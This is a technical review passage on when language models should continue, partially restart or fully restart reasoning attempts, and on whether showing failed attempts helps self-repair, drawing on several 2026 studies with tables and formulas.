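Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested this decision on four commercial models from 2026, though not the strongest now available. The models wrote proofs for 57 olympiad problems in blocks of 200,000 tokens. In a long attempt, the model alternated between criticising and revising a proof in the same session. A proof at the end of any block counted as a success if a grading model judged it essentially correct. Human medallists agreed with the grader on 48 of 50 proofs.

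Write $s(k)$ for the chance of solving a problem within $k$ blocks. An attempt that is still unsolved after $k$ blocks should continue for another $h$ if

$$\frac{s(k+h)-s(k)}{1-s(k)} > s(h).$$

Hasan and colleagues predict these chances by separating the stage in which the model finds an approach that works from the stage in which it carries it out. If the model has the same chance of finding an approach in every block and always completes the proof in that block, continuing and restarting are equally good. If good approaches are rare and take more than one block to carry out, one long attempt is best. If some of the approaches the model adopts will never lead to a proof, short attempts are best. These results correspond to the three examples of running times above.

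To illustrate the middle result, suppose the model has a 10% chance of finding an approach in each block. Once it finds one, it completes the proof in the same block 20% of the time and otherwise in the next. A new attempt therefore has a 2% chance of succeeding in its first block. An attempt that has failed for one block has a 10% chance of succeeding in the next, because it may already contain the right approach.

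To measure the second stage, the researchers gave the models a correct outline of at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 within eight blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first and 153 within eight, so it had more to gain from continuing. The next table compares three policies for using one more block. It shows how many fewer successes each policy averaged, out of 171 attempts, than choosing the better action for each problem in hindsight.

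| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Follow the two-stage prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |

For three of the models, always continuing and always restarting differed by about one success or less. With only three continued attempts per problem, differences that small may be chance. Muse did much better with restarts. Given eight blocks in total, it succeeded at least once in 93 of 171 trials when it made four attempts of two blocks, and in 77 when it made two attempts of four blocks.

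Muse often stopped too soon. An attempt could end early if two reviews in a row found no gap in the proof, and 38 of Muse's 171 eight-block attempts ended this way without producing a correct proof. Allowing more computation for such an attempt achieves nothing because it has already ended, so part of the benefit of restarting came from trying again after the reviews had missed the errors in a proof.

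Muse's earlier reasoning also seems to have hindered it. The researchers took 71 Muse attempts that had failed for three blocks and then supplied the outline. Muse solved 17 in the next block, but 34 when it started a new attempt with the outline. Opus solved 20 of 48 in both conditions, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 45 when given the outline late and 30 when given it at the start. This is fairly direct evidence that keeping failed reasoning in the context harms some models' performance but barely affects others.

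Setting a cutoff may change how a model works on a problem. The cutoff formula assumes that an attempt proceeds in the same way until the software stops it, but the prompts in this experiment stated each attempt's total budget. Muse solved 27.0% of problems in the first block when its budget was one block, and 34.8% when its budget was two. The other models' first-block scores differed by less than two points between one-block and eight-block attempts. Hasan and colleagues did not test whether the stated budget caused Muse's difference. If it did, attempts measured under a long limit would poorly predict Muse's performance under a short one.

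### When nothing can confirm a success

Restart theory assumes that an attempt either succeeds or keeps running, but language models can also finish with a wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$. One gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

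Let $R(c)$ and $W(c)$ be the chances that an attempt has finished with a right or a wrong answer by the cutoff. With a verifier, wrong answers only add to the cost, because the software rejects them and tries again. Without one, software that restarts unfinished attempts and accepts the first finished answer is right with probability

$$\frac{R(c)}{R(c)+W(c)}.$$

More restarts don't improve how often the accepted answer is right, but a different cutoff might. If 40% of attempts reach the right answer within 2,000 tokens and 10% reach a wrong one, the accepted answer is right 80% of the time. If those figures are 60% and 30% within 8,000 tokens, it is right 67% of the time.

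There is some evidence for this pattern. On MATH problems, Jiang and colleagues found that the rate of correct completions rose early and then declined for all ten open model configurations they tested. For some, wrong completions later became more common than right ones. These rates again combine easy and hard problems. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a comparison within problems, which found that longer answers were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that received both right and wrong answers. On the other 28%, a short cutoff could favour the wrong answers.

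Independent attempts also share the model's misconceptions, so a restart may repeat the last attempt's mistake. If the model can see the failed attempt when it restarts, it might avoid the mistake or copy it.

A full restart also throws away correct work. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, and a perfect check follows every step. The model needs 2,046 steps on average if it goes back to the beginning after each mistake, but only 20 if it retries just the failed step.

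The saving depends on the quality of the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that allows up to $r$ tries at each of $N$ steps and keeps the first result that passes. If the check rejects a share $\rho$ of results, and a share $a$ of those it accepts are wrong, the chance of completing every step correctly is at least

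$$\left[(1-\rho^r)(1-a)\right]^N.$$

Extra tries make the software less likely to run out of tries, but they don't reduce $a$. With 100 steps, 12 tries per step and half of all results rejected, the formula gives about a 96% chance of success if one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance is about 36%, and unlimited tries would raise it only to 37%.

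## What happened when models were restarted partway through a problem?

Retrying only the failed step saves a lot of work, but it requires a check that can find that step. A chain of thought has no such check built in, so the software has to estimate whether the chain has gone wrong and, if so, where to cut it. Four studies from 2026 tested cuts in different places. Models did badly in two of them when they continued from the beginning of a failed chain, but did well in the other two when they continued from a late point in a chain. These results can all be true because the researchers cut different kinds of chains and allowed different lengths for the new endings.

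### Continuing from wrong answers

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, tested whether models recover from a bad start. They gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, problems from AMC 2023 (an American school contest easier than AIME) and another, DeepScaleR-1.5B, problems from AIME 2025. They took responses that ended in a wrong answer, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each, and had the model write a new ending. They compared the accuracy of these endings with that of fresh attempts at the same problem.

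The more of a wrong response the model kept, the worse it did. The looser of two criteria counted a prefix as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to below 30%. For most wrong responses, the first 20% was enough to cause a significant drop. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model rarely recovers once its early reasoning is misguided.

One of the long responses in the paper fits this account less well. The problem asks for which values of k a certain line touches a circle. The model correctly derived the line's equation, $-8x + 6y + 8k + 7 = 0$. It then tried a second derivation, misplaced the two points that define the line, and got $-6k$ instead of $8k$. The early reasoning was sound, so cutting the response just before the second derivation would have kept a correct equation.

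### Training a model to start again

Wang and colleagues then trained models to decide when to restart. The prompt gives the model the option of ending an attempt by writing "It's better to redo the question". Models did this 0.5% of the time before this training and over 30% of the time afterward.

For each training problem, the model writes eight responses. The software cuts each one at a random point in its first 80%, and the model writes eight continuations from each of the resulting prefixes. A continuation earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it ends in a request to start again, it earns the estimated chance that starting again will succeed:

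$$r = P_{\text{right}} \cdot \frac{1-P_{\text{redo}}^{\,R}}{1-P_{\text{redo}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{right}}$ and $P_{\text{redo}}$ are the shares of continuations from the other seven prefixes that ended in a right answer and in a restart, respectively, and $R$ is the maximum number of rounds. Suppose 40% of those continuations are right, 30% are wrong and 30% end in a restart, and the model has two rounds. It has a 40% chance of succeeding in the first round and a 30% chance of restarting, after which it again has a 40% chance of succeeding. The reward is therefore 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.52. With the five rounds that Wang and colleagues allowed, it would be 0.57.

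In the two-round example, the model gets a higher expected reward by answering if its current line of thought has a better than 52% chance of being right, and by restarting if the chance is lower. The reward includes no penalty for using tokens. A model with a fixed number of tokens left should restart less readily, because a new attempt would have fewer tokens available than the old one.

The Re² paper compares Re² with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards only the final answer. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens during training. The scores below are percentages, and the averages cover AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, GSM8K and GPQA.

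| Model | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, Re² | Average, DAPO | Average, Re² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 2.8 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 10.3 | 19.0 | 41.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.6 | 21.2 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.5 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 15.7 | 23.4 | 47.4 | 52.9 |

The Re² models kept restarting until they gave an answer, so they could use more tokens per problem than the DAPO models. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave both the same number of samples, counted every restart as a sample, and took a majority vote among the answers. Re² did consistently better with more than 64 samples. With few samples it could do worse, because many samples on hard problems ended in a restart and gave no answer to count. Re² also made better use of extra tokens than three other methods in a separate test on AIME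 2025.

The gain depends on the model restarting mainly the attempts that have gone wrong. On one group of problems, the DAPO model was right 51.2% of the time and the Re² model 81.7%. If attempts still led to right answers as often as before, replacing about three quarters of the wrong answers with restarts would be enough to produce the higher score, while restarting at random would leave the score unchanged.

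Wang and colleagues also read samples of the restarts. Early in training, the models tended to restart for superficial reasons, such as running close to the length limit or switching repeatedly between ideas. Later, their restarts depended more on whether the approach was sound.

### Cutting before the first wrong step

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought just before they went wrong, to keep any correct work that came earlier. They collected chains from four open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, working on competition problems that at least one of the four had failed. Another model, GLM-4.7, read each chain and marked the first "wrong commitment", such as a false assumption or an unjustified leap that restricted the reasoning after it. They called the commitment a "thinking trap" if the model that made it never corrected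 it. Of 484 failures, 89% contained a trap. Two people who checked 100 of GLM-4.7's judgements reached 93% agreement.

The 89% is less striking than it sounds, because every wrong solution goes wrong somewhere, and GLM-4.7 was given the correct answer and told to find where. Failed chains are also, by definition, the ones that didn't recover. The labelled data include successful chains too. On problems that three of the four models solved, 53% of the chains contained a wrong commitment, but only about a quarter of the chains can have ended in a wrong answer. By that rough calculation, the models recovered from about half of their wrong commitments.

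Chen and colleagues then compared places to cut the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it continued from just before the trap, 6.7% when it continued from a later point where it had questioned or checked its own work, and 4.3% when it continued from random points. The 4-billion-parameter model got 13.9% from cuts at the trap and 9.5% from later ones, and the 8-billion-parameter model got 16.5% and 10.4%. Removing the mistake therefore helped more than giving the model another chance to correct it. The later cuts may have had a slight disadvantage, because the prefix and its new ending together had to fit into 32,000 tokens.

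The experiment did not include full restarts, so it isn't clear that the part before the trap was worth keeping. In 44.4% of cases the trap lay in the first fifth of the chain, so cutting there was almost a full restart. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model whose failures had even less worth keeping. Only 32.9% of them contained an equation that a checker could identify as false, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning followed by an identifiable error. For the rest, repairing the solution meant writing a new one. This model was weak, with an average accuracy of 27.8%, and stronger models may get further before their first mistake.

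In real use, nobody has the correct answer to help find the trap, so Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict where the trap is and how likely the chain is to recover by itself. If recovery looks likely, their software leaves the chain alone. Otherwise it cuts the chain before the predicted trap and generates a new ending. For the least promising chains, it also makes sampling more random or adds an instruction to rethink the problem. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths and science problems.

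| Model | Failures with a trap | Accuracy, normal attempts | Accuracy, with cutting | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92.9% | 48.9% | 50.6% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 64.5% | 69.1% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 20% |

They describe this as a comparison at equal computation because each method starts from four chains per problem, but cutting used 31% more tokens overall. The accuracy for normal attempts is the average over the four chains, which is what a single attempt would score, not the result of a vote among them. They tested one way of choosing among four attempts, a learned scoring model, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 66.0%. Cutting was more accurate than that but used more computation.

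The largest model did not benefit from restarts. Chen and colleagues suggest that its chains were often nearly correct, so cutting them discarded good work, and that the predictor couldn't locate the mistakes well enough. Across all the models, the predictor found the exact segment in 29% of the cases where it detected a trap, and it was off by 9 segments on average in chains of about 56 segments.

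Cutting too readily also hurt a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its average accuracy on four of the problem sets was 71.5% with normal attempts, 69.1% when the software cut at every suspected trap, and 73.9% when the software did not cut the more promising chains.

### Giving fresh attempts the same number of tokens

A model can succeed from a long prefix just because most of the work is already done. *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, by Yigit Utku Bulut, tests whether the prefix was a good use of tokens by comparing it with fresh attempts that have the same total number of tokens. If a model has a 3,000-token prefix and may write 1,024 more tokens, a fresh attempt gets 4,024.

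Bulut tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty, giving 178 model-problem pairs. For each pair, the model wrote one long chain of reasoning. Bulut cut this chain at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and had the model generate at least four continuations from each point, allowing 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. The model also made four fresh attempts at each of four budgets, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

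Without the fresh attempts, the results would have been misleading. In several of Ministral's chains, most continuations suddenly succeeded after a certain point. This looked like a breakthrough, but it was just the point at which the remaining work fitted into the 1,024 tokens allowed for each continuation. When continuations could use 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens.

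Only one of the 178 pairs had a prefix that seemed to give the model something it could not easily get by starting again. The criteria were that at least three quarters of the continuations succeeded, that their success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of equally long fresh attempts, and that fewer than three quarters of 4,096-token fresh attempts succeeded.

Long prefixes could still save tokens. Bulut looked more closely at 13 problems on which Ministral's continuations succeeded reliably only from the last cut. On nine of them, the total length fell within the range of budgets covered by the fresh attempts, and continuing beat restarting on all nine, by a median of 31 points. Matching the total length on the other four would have required fresh attempts of 9,216 tokens. Compared with fresh attempts of 8,192 tokens, continuing did better on two of these problems and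 tied on the other two.

Fresh attempts succeeded more often with larger token budgets. With the largest budget, they reached a 75% success rate on 11 of the 13 problems, and on 9 they matched the success rate of attempts that continued from the prefix. Bulut concludes that long reasoning mostly let the model reach the same success rate with fewer tokens, rather than solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

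This comparison favors restarting more than a real run would, because a real restart can't recover the tokens already used. With only 1,024 tokens left, continuing would look much better still. Starting from scratch on the main group of 49 problems, which leaves out those it could solve almost at once, Ministral solved 79% with 8,192 tokens but none with 1,024.

Gemma, by contrast, solved only 10% to 12% of such problems at any budget, so neither longer attempts nor restarts helped much. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes failures due to unlucky sampling, which more attempts can fix, from failures that persist however often the model tries. The paper argues that the pattern across a problem's failed attempts can help tell the two apart, even without reading the text.

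Many prefixes were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Bulut took 148 cases with mixed results and increased the number of continuations for each to eight. Of these cases, 55 succeeded at most twice, 38 succeeded at least six times, and the other 55 succeeded three to five times. Software that classifies every chain as either bound to fail or bound to succeed would misrepresent that last group.

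### Restarting from the last steps

In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) measured what happens when a model restarts from different points in a reasoning chain. They tested nine models, with 8 to 123 billion parameters, on six sets of maths, science and programming problems, covering 41 of the 54 possible combinations. They divided each chain into at most 12 segments and usually generated four continuations from each boundary. They did not restart from the beginning of the chain, so this part of the study has no full restarts.

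The best one or two places in each chain had a success rate 14.8 points above that of the average place. This figure is inflated because the same continuations were used both to pick the best places and to measure their success rates. The same problem inflated the result when Guan and colleagues picked the best stopping points.

Atri and Luo therefore repeated the measurement, using separate continuations for choosing and for scoring. On five combinations, the advantage was 14.25 points when they used the same eight continuations for both, and 4.25 points when they used four to choose the places and the other four to score them. In two larger checks, it was 5.5 and 11.0 points. Where a model restarts seems to matter, but much less than the first figure suggests.

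A small network trained to choose where to restart without seeing any continuations did better than choosing at random, but no better than a rule that always restarts from the last one or two boundaries. Giving the network more information, such as the model's confidence in each token or scores from a model that grades individual steps, didn't noticeably help.

Restarting from the end also beat voting in one test, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B worked on 100 MATH problems three times each. With restarts from the end, it got 83.0% right and used 77% as many generated tokens as a vote among four separate attempts. Voting with the same number of tokens got 77.8% right, a difference of 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 9.8). There was no clear difference with Qwen3-32B, the only other model for which this comparison was possible.

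Late restarts may have outperformed voting partly because of the token limit. Each request could generate at most 8,192 tokens, and an attempt that reached the limit without giving an answer was not counted in the vote. A restart from the end of such an attempt was a new request, so it presumably had up to 8,192 more tokens to finish. Voting also helped little, raising accuracy only from 77.1% with one attempt to 78.0% with four. On a problem set where voting helps more, late restarts would face a stronger baseline.

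Late restarts reduce the amount of text generated because the model rewrites only the end of the chain, but the overall savings are smaller. In a separate test that also counted the text the model had to read, late restarts used 9% fewer tokens than voting but took 11% longer, since a restart has to wait for the original chain.

### Why the four results can all be true

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we ask how prefixes would do if nobody selected them by their results. Suppose an attempt has a fixed total budget, and let $V_t$ be its chance of succeeding given the first $t$ tokens it has written. Averaged over all attempts at a problem,

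$$E[V_t] = P(\text{a fresh attempt succeeds}).$$

The success rates from good and bad prefixes average out to the success rate of fresh attempts, as in the earlier example with a budget of 10,000 tokens. This holds for every $t$ if finished attempts count as 1 when right and 0 when wrong. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves this for robots attempting a task. The proof uses only the rules of conditional probability, so it also applies to text.

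Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a good approach, which succeeds 80% of the time, and half with a bad one, which succeeds 20% of the time. Fresh attempts then succeed 50% of the time. Among the attempts that fail, 80% began with the bad approach. If we keep the beginnings of these failed attempts and generate new endings, 32% of the new endings will succeed. If we do the same with successful attempts, 68% will.

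In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy depended on the partial response it continued from. On 131 MATH problems that the model sometimes solved, fresh attempts were right 50.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 38.3% when the model continued from the first 30% of a wrong response, and rose to 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a right one.

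The prefixes that Wang and colleagues cut from wrong answers are like the failed attempts in the example. The harm is real, because a chain that has failed is more likely to have begun badly. Once a verifier rejects an answer, its chain belongs to the failed group, so a fresh attempt is the better choice if enough tokens remain to complete it.

While a chain is still running, the software has no record of which group it belongs to. In the example, the average running chain is as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt, at 50%, and restarting would waste the tokens already used. Restarting is worthwhile only if the software can distinguish good approaches from bad ones. If it could recognise every bad approach and replace it with one fresh attempt, the success rate would rise from 50% to 65%. The training reward in Re² teaches models to make this distinction. Its estimate of the fresh success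 rate relies on the same averaging, with continuations from other prefixes standing in for fresh attempts. This works because nobody selected those prefixes for being right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested new endings on chains that had gone wrong, where cutting before the mistake is bound to look better than cutting after it. When applied to all chains, the same policy also cuts some that would have succeeded, which may be why it lowered the 120-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

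Bulut's nine cases have the opposite bias. Bulut included a problem in the group of 13 only if at least six of eight continuations from the last cut had succeeded, then compared this high success rate with that of fresh attempts. If the comparison had covered every prefix, the average difference at equal total length should have been close to zero. The nine wins show that a good prefix can save many tokens, but not that a typical prefix does.

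Atri and Luo included chains with right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose 80% of chains end in the right answer, and restarting from the last step gives the right answer 95% of the time for those chains and 20% of the time for the others. Late restarts then succeed 80% of the time overall, but a researcher who looked only at the failed chains would see a 20% success rate and conclude that late restarts hardly work.

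This doesn't explain why late restarts did better than earlier ones, because with a fixed total budget the average success rate should be about the same at every restart point. But in most of the combinations the total wasn't fixed. Each continuation could use up to 1,024 new tokens wherever it began, so a late restart had less left to write and more tokens in total. The same limit caused Bulut's false breakthroughs.

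| Study | Which chains the test used | Fresh attempts for comparison | Which choice the design favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Chains with wrong answers | Yes | Restarting |
| Chen and colleagues | Chains with a wrong commitment | No | Cutting before the mistake |
| *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, the nine cases | Chains whose continuations usually succeeded | Yes, with equal total length | Continuing |
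| Atri and Luo | All chains | Only in the voting test | Cutting late |

The effect of a bad prefix also depends on training. Kim and colleagues trained their model to continue from the beginnings of wrong responses. Afterwards, keeping the first 30% of a wrong response lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 12.0, so a model trained this way has less to gain from a restart. The model also depended less on good beginnings, which raised its accuracy by 12.1 points instead of 20.0. Its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 40.6% to 44.5%.

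### What an unselected test would look like

In a fair test, researchers would choose chains without regard to their final answers. They would stop every chain still running after, say, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. They would use fixed token counts rather than half of each chain's final length because the halfway point depends on when the chain will end, and long chains are more often wrong. From each stopping point, the model would continue the chain, return to an earlier point, or start again from the original question, with the same number of new tokens in each case. The researchers would report the average result over all the chains they stopped.

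The researchers could also look for groups of chains that do better with a restart. They could use only information available when the software has to decide whether to restart, such as the length of the chain so far or a prediction of whether it will fail. The section on monitoring covers whether such predictions work. To avoid the bias that Atri and Luo found, the researchers would have to choose the groups with one set of continuations and measure the benefit with another.

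The olympiad experiment by Hasan and colleagues came close to this for full restarts. They compared continuing and restarting across all attempts that were still unsolved, whatever happened to them later. With $s(k)$ again standing for the chance of solving a problem within $k$ blocks, the advantage of continuing for another $h$ blocks, averaged over problems, is

$$E\big[\,s(k+h)-s(k)-(1-s(k))\,s(h)\,\big].$$

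Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time within $k$ blocks, 50% of the time within $k+h$, and 20% of the time in a fresh attempt of $h$ blocks. Continuing adds 10 percentage points. Restarting the 60% of attempts that are still unsolved adds 12, which is 2 points better. Problems that the model nearly always solves early have little influence on the average, which is appropriate because the software rarely has to choose between continuing and restarting on them.

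That experiment did not test partial restarts, which require access that developers of commercial models generally don't give outsiders. The largest models in the four studies that cut reasoning chains partway through had 120 to 123 billion parameters, and none of them was among the strongest models of late 2026.

A reliable test would also need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 continuations and as many fresh attempts, assuming every result was independent. They would need more if they ran several continuations from the same prefix, because those results are not fully independent. Bulut made four fresh attempts per problem at each budget, which is enough to reveal large differences but not a five-point difference on a single problem.

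## Should a new attempt see the failed one?

When a test or reviewer rejects an attempt, the software can restart the model with only the original task or also show it the failed attempt. The model might learn from the failed attempt or copy it. Coding agents commonly show the model its failed program with the test results and ask for a correction, which researchers call self-repair.

### Four ways to retry a program

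Self-repair looks effective compared with a single attempt, but some of that gain comes from the extra try, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared self-repair with blind resampling, where every retry restarts from the original task and the model gets as many retries as it would with feedback. Any remaining difference must come from what the model sees.

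Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model from 2024, on the 378 short Python tasks in MBPP+. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts, with one of four additions to the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

| Added to the original task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
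| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, and an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Blind resampling added 18.3 percentage points, while self-repair with test results seems to add 12.2. Of the 164 tasks the model failed at first, it later solved 69 by blind resampling and 46 by self-repair.

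The notice shows the failed program but gives no details about the failure, which separates the effect of seeing the program from the effect of seeing the test results. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, seeing the old program lowered the final score by 6 to 7 points compared with blind resampling. Adding the test results raised the score by 0 to 2.6 points, which could be chance. At 7 billion parameters, none of the differences was clear. Blind resampling also generated the fewest tokens at every size. At 1.5 billion parameters, it used 63,000 for the whole set, compared with 129,000 for test results and 345,000 for diagnosis.

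### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt that it can see. Verma scored how similar each program's text was to that of the previous one, with 1 meaning identical. Showing the failed program raised the average score by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of retries made with the failed program visible were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. A nearly identical program will usually fail the same tests. Asking for a diagnosis first made the programs somewhat less similar but used many more tokens.

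The harm appears to come from the model's own failed work, as in self-conditioning, rather than from the longer prompt. Adding two solved programs from other tasks had no measurable effect.

The penalty also appeared in two DeepSeek-Coder models. Across six configurations, it shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose (correlation 0.96). Verma's explanation is that all the models stay about equally close to their failed programs, but a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

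Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that solves more tasks at first has fewer failed tasks where seeing the old attempt could hurt it. The weakest model solved 20.1% at first and lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed programs, which is 17% of the tasks it had failed. Qwen 3B solved 59.8% at first and lost 6.9 points, which is also 17% of its failed tasks. The loss per failed task was clearly smaller only for the two largest models, at 11% and 7%, so the evidence that anchoring does less harm as models improve comes mostly from those two.

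Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, examined why models repeat themselves, using six even smaller models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When an agent calls a tool incorrectly, the software normally adds both the failed call and the error message to the context. Let $a$ be the failed call and $C$ the context before it. Gumaan measured how much the probability of writing $a$ again changed, and split the change into two parts:

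$$\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{P(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}{P(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{P(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}.$$

Here "neutral" is a reply that acknowledges the call without revealing whether it worked. The first term on the right is the effect of having the call's wording in the context, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed.

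The wording accounted for 83% of the effect. When the models had to choose among four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase.

Deleting the failed call altogether caused more repetition than any other method Gumaan tried. Because the models always chose the most probable token, restoring the original context made them write the same call again. Blind resampling only makes sense when the software picks tokens partly at random, as Verma's did on every retry.

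Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that failed attempts in the context also harm agents on real software issues. If attempts were independent, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, should reach 98.6% within three attempts, but it reached only 81.2%. In Yang's model, the gap comes from a sevenfold increase in errors per step after a failure. Differences in difficulty between issues could explain the gap just as well. An agent that always solved 73% of the issues and had an 11% chance on each of the others would succeed on about 76% of single attempts, as in Yang's data, and solve 81% of the issues within three, even if each attempt started with a clean context.

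### What a model could learn from a mistake

Attempts made without seeing earlier failures can be extremely inefficient on long problems, because the model learns nothing from those failures. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, calculate how much the model could gain by learning from them. They treat reasoning as a path through a tree, where each point is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. After a failed attempt, the model reflects on its path and names one step as wrong, which makes it less likely to take that step again.

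More precisely, a model gives each possible next step a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If $\ell_0$ is the original score of a step and the model has named that step as wrong $n$ times, the new score is

$$\ell = \ell_0 - \eta n.$$

Each time the model names the step, its odds against the alternatives fall by a factor of $e^{\eta}$.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step has two options, and only one complete path is right. A model that chooses at random needs $2^{20}$ attempts on average, or about a million. Now suppose that each failure reveals the first wrong step and the model never takes that step again. Each failure settles one of the 20 steps, so the model can fail at most 20 times. On average it fails about 18 times, because it sometimes guesses the last few unsettled steps correctly.

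The saving depends on finding mistakes early in the path. Ruling out a wrong first step eliminates the 524,288 paths that begin with it, while ruling out a wrong last step eliminates only one. Wolf and colleagues prove that on a problem with $n$ steps, if the model identifies mistakes only in the second half of the path until it has eliminated all the wrong steps there, its chance of choosing the right first step can stay the same for $2^{n/2}$ attempts. In the 20-step example, it would still be choosing the first step at random after a thousand failures. For long problems, this feedback gives no real advantage over blind attempts.

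Their main theorem covers imperfect reflection. Suppose there is one correct path, and each partial solution has at most $W$ possible next steps. Once the same first mistake has occurred $m$ times, the model names it with probability at least $p$ after each further failure. At every point on the correct path, the model originally gives the right next step a probability of at least $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds the solution within

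$$\tilde{O}\!\left(nWm+\frac{nW}{p\,\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{p^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

attempts, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the problem, while the number of blind attempts can grow exponentially.

The model doesn't have to find the first mistake every time, but consistently finding it late adds a lot of work. If it names a step up to $\Delta$ places after the mistake, the middle term grows by a factor of $1+W+\dots+W^{\Delta}$, where $W$ is the number of options per step. For $W=2$, that factor is 15 for a delay of three steps and 2,047 for a delay of ten.

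Real models may not meet these conditions. Wolf and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model could sometimes locate the first error in simple arithmetic and equations, but these are much easier to check than competition maths. Even the predictor that Chen and colleagues trained to find wrong commitments usually failed to pinpoint them. The theorem also assumes that a model never resumes from a partial solution it has already rejected, but Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models often do this when they fail.

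Seeing a failed attempt can also anchor the model, making it more likely to repeat a wrong step, which corresponds to a negative $\eta$ in the theory. Wolf and colleagues prove that raising the score of a wrong step lowers the chance of success. They were considering steps that are praised by mistake, but the same calculation applies when a model copies a step because the failed attempt is in its context.

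The new score depends only on which steps the model has identified as wrong. In the 20-step example, a new attempt would need only a list of at most 20 errors, not the failed attempts.

### Stronger models and specific feedback

Larger and newer models may be better at using an error message without copying the mistake. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tested agents on command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 repeated a failed strategy in 9.8% of runs, compared with 27.8% for GPT-OSS-120B and 40.7% for Grok 4.20.

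Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared self-repair with blind resampling on 164 short programming tasks, allowing five attempts at each. Blind resampling solved more tasks with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Self-repair solved more with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two methods tied with Qwen3 32B. These differences are only four to six tasks. The methods also differed in more than feedback, since only the blind attempts used random sampling.

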